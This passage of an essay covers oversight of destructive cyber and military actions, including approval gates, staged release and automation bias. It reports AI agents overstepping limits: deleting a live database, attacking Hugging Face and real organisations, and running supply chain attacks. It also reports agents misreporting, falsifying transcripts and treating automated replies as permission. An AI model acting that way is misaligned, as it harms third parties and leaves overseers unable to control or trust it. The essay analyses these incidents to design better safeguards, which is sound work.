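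A sender can instead limit where the command does damage, even if it spreads further. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reached around 100,000 computers but did its main damage only where it found the particular equipment that Iran used to enrich uranium. Outside experts estimate that it broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Its designers had also set a date in 2012 after which it would stop spreading. The owners of the other computers still had to remove the software.

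As with a weapon's limits, the date is easier to enforce than the restriction to one kind of target, because a hospital might use the same controller as a weapons factory.

### How governments authorise offensive operations

In 2012, President Obama signed PPD-20, a secret directive that was leaked the following year. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, including deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with NSPM-13, which lets the president delegate authority for some operations to the defence secretary, with less consultation between departments on each one. The Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022 and, according to press reports, kept most of the delegation.

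NSPM-13 is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the authority it delegates may cover an operation in which an AI agent chooses the target or sends the command. They also cannot tell whether its limits apply to the network entered, the damage done or both. Restricting which networks may be entered does not necessarily contain the damage, since NotPetya did harm far beyond the networks it first entered.

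Congress has a role mainly after an operation. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. This may help lawmakers change the rules for later operations, but malware like NotPetya would have spread around the world before the notice was due.

American policy on autonomous weapons adds no check, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities. An agent that selects and disables networks on its own does not need the senior review required for an equally autonomous drone, though it must still comply with the law of war and the operation's orders. NSPM-11 requires that people be able to correct an AI system, but this would not prevent an accident like CrowdStrike's, where engineers withdrew the update within 78 minutes, after the damage was done.

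Agents may soon play a larger part in these operations. In its cyber strategy of 6 March, the White House promises to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Another Just Security article argues that governments will inevitably use long-running agents for offensive operations. It cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a group linked to China used Claude with little human input. Private companies own most of the networks involved, which further complicates the question of authority. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), Baldoni writes that the United States is only starting to define how governments should work with these companies against AI-powered threats.

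### Safeguards that civilian organisations already use

Companies face the same three problems whenever they update or delete something important. One safeguard is dual authorisation, which requires a second person to approve the command, like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It fails if the second person relies on the first person's description of the command. For example, an administrator who means to erase a test database may type the name of the live one, and a colleague who reads only "erase the test database" will approve the command.

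Staged release limits the spread of a harmful change because the sender applies it to a few machines and checks the results before continuing. CrowdStrike checked its update before release, but a fault in its automated validation software let the bad update through, and the company sent this type of update to all customers at once. If it had started with 10,000 machines and stopped when some of them crashed, it would have spared more than 99.8 percent of the machines it disabled. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these updates.

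The usual objection to delaying a security update is that customers remain exposed to attackers while they wait. Suppose an update is meant for a million machines, attackers break into 0.1 percent of unprotected machines each day, and one update in 1,000 disables every machine it reaches.

| Method | Expected machines disabled by the update | Expected machines attacked while waiting |
|---|---|---|
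| Everyone at once | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 percent first, then a day's wait | 10 | 990 |
| 1 percent first, then an hour's wait | 10 | 41 |

Waiting a day brings no benefit on average, but waiting an hour prevents about 95 percent of the expected harm. An hour is enough only for faults that appear quickly, like CrowdStrike's. A fault that slowly corrupts data would pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

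Staged release also protects against accidents better than against deliberate operations. An attacker has little use for it, because damaging one machine warns the owner of the others.

Backups make a destructive command reversible only if the command cannot reach them too. An agent with permission to erase both a database and its backups can destroy all the data with two commands, so access to the backups should require credentials the agent does not have. The backups should also go back to before the damage began. If a company keeps 30 daily copies and someone notices a fault 40 days after it began to corrupt the data, every copy contains corrupted data.

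A company can also design the command so that it can be undone for a set period. Many storage services hide a deleted file and keep it for 30 days so that people can restore it, which takes only some extra storage. The owner loses this protection if an agent can also empty the store of deleted files.

Militaries could design attacks in a similar way. An attacker who wants to stop a port for a week could encrypt its computers instead of erasing them, then hand over the key when the conflict ends. The attacker would have to keep the key safe, and the victim would have to trust the key enough to use it. Commanders may prefer permanent damage if they fear the enemy will recover too soon. Even if the key restored every computer, it would not undo what happened while the port was closed, such as a missed delivery of medicine.

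### Agents that acted outside their scope

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has caused destruction like NotPetya's. But agents have repeatedly gone beyond what people asked of them, and these incidents show how well each safeguard worked.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test could not reach live data.

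A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened, based mostly on the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

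The agents began exchanging messages on 8 July and started the attack on 11 July, so someone watching the messages would have had more than two days to stop them. But reviewers cannot fully rely on the records afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. The researchers also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

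OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued after recognising the company was real. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

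In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which an automatic security system removed after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 machines. As with CrowdStrike, the removal prevented further harm but did not undo the harm already done. The model then used credentials from one of those machines to enter more of a security company's systems.

Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, and these affected three organisations. A random check of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88 percent chance of missing all six. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not find them until late July.

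AISI also disclosed an incident of its own, from 25 to 28 July. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test attempts, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI says that two of the 19 involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

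| Incident | How people found it | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user noticed | His lost time; he restored the data |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible | Whatever the agents had learned from its systems |
| Anthropic's three cases | Anthropic reviewed old test runs; the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing | The agents' access to private data |
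| AISI's tests | CyberScoop reports that staff noticed unusual data transfers | No known harm, because the attempts failed |

The harm in these incidents was mostly restorable or limited. Victims could change their passwords and clean their machines, but they could not undo the exposure of their private data. The harm was limited partly by luck, because Anthropic's models were looking for a piece of secret information. The same access might have let an agent with a different task erase the database instead of reading it.

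AISI then tested how often such behaviour occurs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations in which models could attack software outside their task. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

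These rates do not predict how often the released model would do this. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be correct, since the tests gave the models different tasks.

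GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent's request for permission therefore does not work as a check if the agent can go ahead whatever the reply.

### Automated defence and the speed of attacks

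Network defenders may have much less time than those planning an attack. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a defender who waits for human review will lose to an attacker who does not. According to an industry tracker cited in the article, the average time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below a minute by 2028.

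The security executive Kevin Mandia shares this worry, predicting "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. Automatic defence is also already common. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) propose limits on agents that defend networks, and note that existing systems choose defensive actions within milliseconds under preset constraints.

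MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disagrees, arguing that "machine speed" describes only a very small subset of cyberattacks. The tracker's figures do not settle this because they measure how long owners have to repair a flaw before someone exploits it somewhere, not how long an intruder needs to do damage after entering a particular network. A company may have only minutes to isolate an infected laptop, which is a good reason to do so without waiting for approval. It may have a day to install an update, so someone can review the update first.

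Speed is also harmful when the defender is wrong. CrowdStrike's update was a defensive measure that reached millions of machines within minutes, and it did more damage than most attacks. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A defender has to keep the network running, which an attacker rarely cares about.

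An article in The Cipher Brief calls for frameworks that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones, because a blanket "human in the loop" rule treats them all alike. The article does not ask for full autonomy, but it warns that people who cannot verify an agent's work may simply approve it, which causes delay without improving safety.

In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, says an agent should have less authority as its actions become harder to reverse or affect more of the network, and some actions should be off limits. He would let an agent isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* would require approval for any action with wide effects or no quick way to undo it, "however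 sure the AI sounds". It also suggests making actions easier to undo, for example by disabling an old firewall rule instead of deleting it.

For small steps, letting an agent act without approval is likely to do less harm than waiting for it. Slankamenac suggests that an organisation might accept that 1 or 2 percent of an agent's actions will be false alarms that someone has to reverse. If an agent isolates 500 laptops in a month and 2 percent are mistakes, ten employees lose their connection. At half an hour each, that is five hours of lost work. If approval takes 20 minutes and an infection doubles every five minutes, one infected machine becomes 16 during the wait.

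It is hard to decide which steps are reversible. An agent can reconnect a laptop in seconds, but disconnecting the computer that runs a patient's ventilator could kill the patient within minutes. The agent has to know what each machine does, and many organisations have incomplete lists of their equipment. The NCSC has proposed a framework for rating the risk of each defensive action and automating the safest first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the centre's Dave Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

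Small reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. Disabling one account is easy to undo, but if an agent disables every administrator's account, nobody can undo anything. A cap on actions taken without approval would prevent this, for instance by making the agent ask after isolating 20 machines. But an agent responding to a fast attack on 1,000 machines would reach the cap almost immediately, so the organisation would need someone on call to raise it. An attacker could also fake signs of infection on important machines to make the agent disconnect them.

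With those limits, letting agents take reversible steps without approval seems reasonable on an organisation's own network, where staff can test the backups and find out what each machine does. Letting an agent strike back at the computers an attack seems to come from is much riskier, because the attacker may have launched it from a hospital's server, and the defender has no way to know whether the hospital has a backup. The White House strategy mentions defence and disruption together, but an agent allowed to disconnect its own organisation's laptops should still need a person's approval before it disables anyone else's machines.

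## Whether human approvers stop the wrong action

A person's approval makes an action safer only if that person refuses when the request is wrong. Accident reports cannot show how often this happens, because investigators write about shots that hit the wrong aircraft but rarely about shots that an officer called off. The reports do show what information approvers had and how long they had to decide. Most of the cases involve older automated weapons and warning systems, not AI agents, but the approvers had a similar task because they had to decide whether to believe what a machine showed them.

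### Wrong shots that people approved

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of a possible threat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter.

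The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up that may explain this. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident* treats the reassigned number as only one possible explanation.

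In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's friend-or-foe signal was not working. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low misclassification rate could produce several wrong targets.

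On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without receiving a reply. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has called Iran's account incomplete.

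In the most recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at jets from its own carrier group in the Red Sea in December 2024. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Air Force Times (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown". According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the friend-or-foe system was failing.

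The captain of the Gettysburg had other information he could have used, and investigators concluded that his decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times.

### False alarms that people recognised

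People did better with several false warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens in American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put 2s in place of zeros in warning messages. The number of reported missiles changed erratically and differed between command centres, and the sensors again detected none.

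In 1983, the Soviet warning system reported one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged on limited evidence that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radars had not confirmed the attack. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so his superiors might still have caught the error if he had passed the warning on.

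In all three alarms, people could compare the warning with something the fault had not affected, such as other sensors or their own knowledge of how an attack would look. On the Gettysburg, the friend-or-foe system should have provided that comparison, but it was failing and the watch didn't know. Expectations probably mattered too. Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, so a missile was a plausible explanation for an unknown object, whereas nobody had ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union.

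### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, whereas the gauges were always right.

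When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students have much less training than a ship's crew, though, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make some approvers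 more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, though the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not test a course.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. An approver of a highly reliable AI agent would see wrong requests far less than 1 percent of the time.

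### People approving the actions of AI agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people who did not work in software and who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3 percent of these unrequested actions and 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

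An approver may also need to know what came before an action to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

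Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four screens, three of which appear here.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The full details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
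| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the likely result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. On violations that depended on a chain of steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Neither study shows how often an officer would approve a wrong strike. Officers are trained and know that lives are at stake, which should make them more careful than the volunteers. But bad requests were very common in both studies, and the volunteers worked for about 10 or 20 minutes, so neither study tested rare errors or long shifts.

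Outside the laboratory, some people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the effect, for example because it showed a script's name but not what the script would do.

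### One wrong request in 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, one of which is wrong, and the approver refuses 90 percent of wrong requests and 1 percent of right ones. On average, the approver refuses about 100 right requests and 0.9 wrong ones, so about 0.9 percent of the refusals are justified.

An approver who handles 40 requests a day takes 250 working days to review 10,000 requests. In that time, the approver blocks a sound request every two or three days, annoying the people who made it, but may never see the wrong one. Supervisors might reasonably ask whether the check is worth the trouble, and the approver may start checking less carefully.

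The table compares this approver with a more lenient one, who refuses only 0.1 percent of right requests but catches only half of the wrong ones, and with one who accepts everything.

| | Right requests refused | Refusals that are justified | Decisions that are correct | Chance of stopping the wrong request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver | 100 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 90% |
| Relaxed approver | 10 | 4.8% | 99.9% | 50% |
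| Accepts everything | 0 | No refusals | 99.99% | 0% |

An organisation that judges its approvers by complaints or overall accuracy will therefore reward them for checking less. It cannot easily measure how likely they are to stop a wrong request, because it gets only about one a year.

The careful approver is worth having only if a wrong action would do more than about 111 times as much harm as a right action does good, by the formula used earlier for prior checks. A mistaken strike on a school would easily meet that condition for most planned strikes, but wrongly isolating a laptop would not. Sending each refused request to a second person for an hour's review would take about 101 hours a year, and it would make false refusals much less harmful because most of the sound actions would go ahead after a delay.

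### Two approvers with the same picture

Two approvers who each miss 10 percent of wrong requests will both miss only 1 percent if they judge independently. A second approver helps less if both rely on the same AI-made summary, because their judgments are then not independent.

Let *c* be the chance that the shared picture hides the error from anyone who relies on it, and *m* the chance that an approver misses an error that the picture does reveal. Then:

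chance that one approver misses it = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

chance that both miss it = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*²

If one approver misses 10 percent of wrong actions, the benefit of adding a second depends on how many of those misses come from errors in the information both approvers see.

| Wrong requests hidden by the shared picture | Missed by both approvers |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
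| 8% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the picture shown to approvers doesn't reveal the error in 8 percent of wrong requests, adding approvers who see the same picture can't reduce the misses below 8 percent. A second approver would be more useful checking evidence from another source.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues, 2000) tested two-person crews in a similar flight task. The crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone. Each person may be less careful when they know someone else is also watching, and the formula does not include this effect.

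An independent judgement cannot stop a wrong action if nobody hears it. During the Iran Air incident, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not report his view.

The Navy found a similar problem in the Gettysburg case. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes, meaning that others failed to challenge a mistake firmly enough. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Another approver might not have helped much unless that person could stop the shot.

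### Targeting with AI support

The dispute over the Israeli military's Lavender system, described earlier, is about both what officers checked and how long they took. Some intelligence officers quoted in the 2024 report said they mostly just confirmed that the target was a man, although the system was wrong about roughly one person in ten. The military replied that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Checking that a target was male usually could not reveal that the software had wrongly identified him as a fighter, which an independent examination could.

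More is known about the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, though the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) relies on anonymous officials who took part in the investigation. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but satellite images showed walls separating the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018.

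An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Before the attack, staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven system with the outdated label. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why.

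Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

These accounts do not establish that AI chose the school or caused the strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack, and that Central Command's leader said people kept the final authority. The officials list overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old data, a rushed schedule and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible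 to verify" that the school was a military target.

A target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before anyone fires. At Minab, many of them may have relied on the same outdated label, so they offered less protection than their number suggests. Staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm might have looked at other evidence, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work. The cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from these units reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised questions.

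### Late overrides and what might improve them

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a military AI system. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives and then see one. If the clues that distinguish a van carrying explosives from an ordinary one are regular enough for a soldier to use, he says, designers can in principle build them into a model. If the clues are too vague for that, he argues, a tired and frightened soldier won't judge them reliably either.

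Any system will miss some real threats and attack some innocent people. Santoro wants political and military leaders to decide the balance between these errors beforehand, because individual operators would decide it differently. Once the system is in use, Santoro wants people to watch for patterns that suggest it is failing, instead of second-guessing each shot.

The Gettysburg case supports much of this. Repairs and joint training before the battle would probably have helped more than another officer with a veto. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its Aegis combat systems. But watching for patterns does not work when the first wrong act does most of the harm, as with a strike on a school. Santoro's claim also covers only operators under extreme time pressure who have "no more information than the system itself possesses". Planned strikes often allow more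 time, and a military can give approvers other information.

**Fewer requests.** Approvers could spend more time on each decision if they saw fewer harmless requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that assesses how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do, then blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. If such a gate removed 9,000 of the right requests in the earlier example, the approver would refuse about 11 of the remaining 1,000, and about 8 percent of those refusals would be justified.

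This works only if the wrong request is not among the 9,000. In Yan's test, software that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in a category the user had forbidden.

Fewer prompts also do not guarantee better decisions. One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of their rules, which left most of the difficult decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 percent among participants who were prompted about every action. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups did not see exactly the same prompts.

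*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than trust. A gate that learns from past approvals could treat them as signs of trust and stop asking for approval of actions that people had been too tired to check.

**Independent information.** The officers who recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 checked directly with the sensors. An approver of a strike could similarly check recent imagery. For software agents, Hossain and colleagues use a separate monitor that records what the agent did and does not rely on the agent's description. In their tests it detected 89.2 percent of violations. When they let it block actions without waiting for a person, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent. The monitor could not detect effects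 it did not record, and a human approver who relied on it would miss them too.

Santoro could reply that designers should give any useful new source to the system too. This would often help, but the system and the approver would then again share any errors in that source. Reserving one source for the approver makes the system somewhat less accurate but makes the approver's check better.

If the approver is unsure, does not answer or runs out of time, the action should not go ahead. According to Iran's investigators, Iranian procedure in 2020 already barred an operator who could not reach the command centre from firing, but the launcher did not enforce this rule. A lock that needed a signal from the command centre would have stopped the missile, but it would also have left the unit defenceless against a real attack while communications were down. Waiting does much less harm for planned strikes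 and the majority of destructive network commands.

A refusal also has to cover every way of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a person denies permission. If an approver refuses a command that erases a database, the agent might try to delete the database's files instead. The block should therefore apply to the database itself, not only to the requested command.

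Airports insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A military could similarly plant errors among strike requests. If it added 100 planted errors to the 10,000 requests in the example, the careful approver would refuse about 191 requests, and almost half of those refusals would be correct. The approver would see a wrong request every two or three days instead of about once a year. Supervisors could also estimate the approver's catch rate. If an approver caught 27 of 30 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between 73 and 98 percent.

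Errors planted to test approvers have to resemble real ones. An approver who learns to spot a hospital with a red cross on its roof may still miss a school with an outdated military label. Planting errors also gives approvers a reason to hope that a strange request is only a test, so they need to treat every request as real.

Rehearsing with live weapons can be deadly. In October 1992, during a NATO exercise, the American carrier USS Saratoga fired two missiles at a Turkish ship about three miles away after members of the missile team mistook a surprise drill for a real order. The missiles hit 17 seconds later and killed five sailors, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. A planted test request should therefore pass through the normal approval screen but have no connection to a weapon, so that nothing fires if the approver accepts it.
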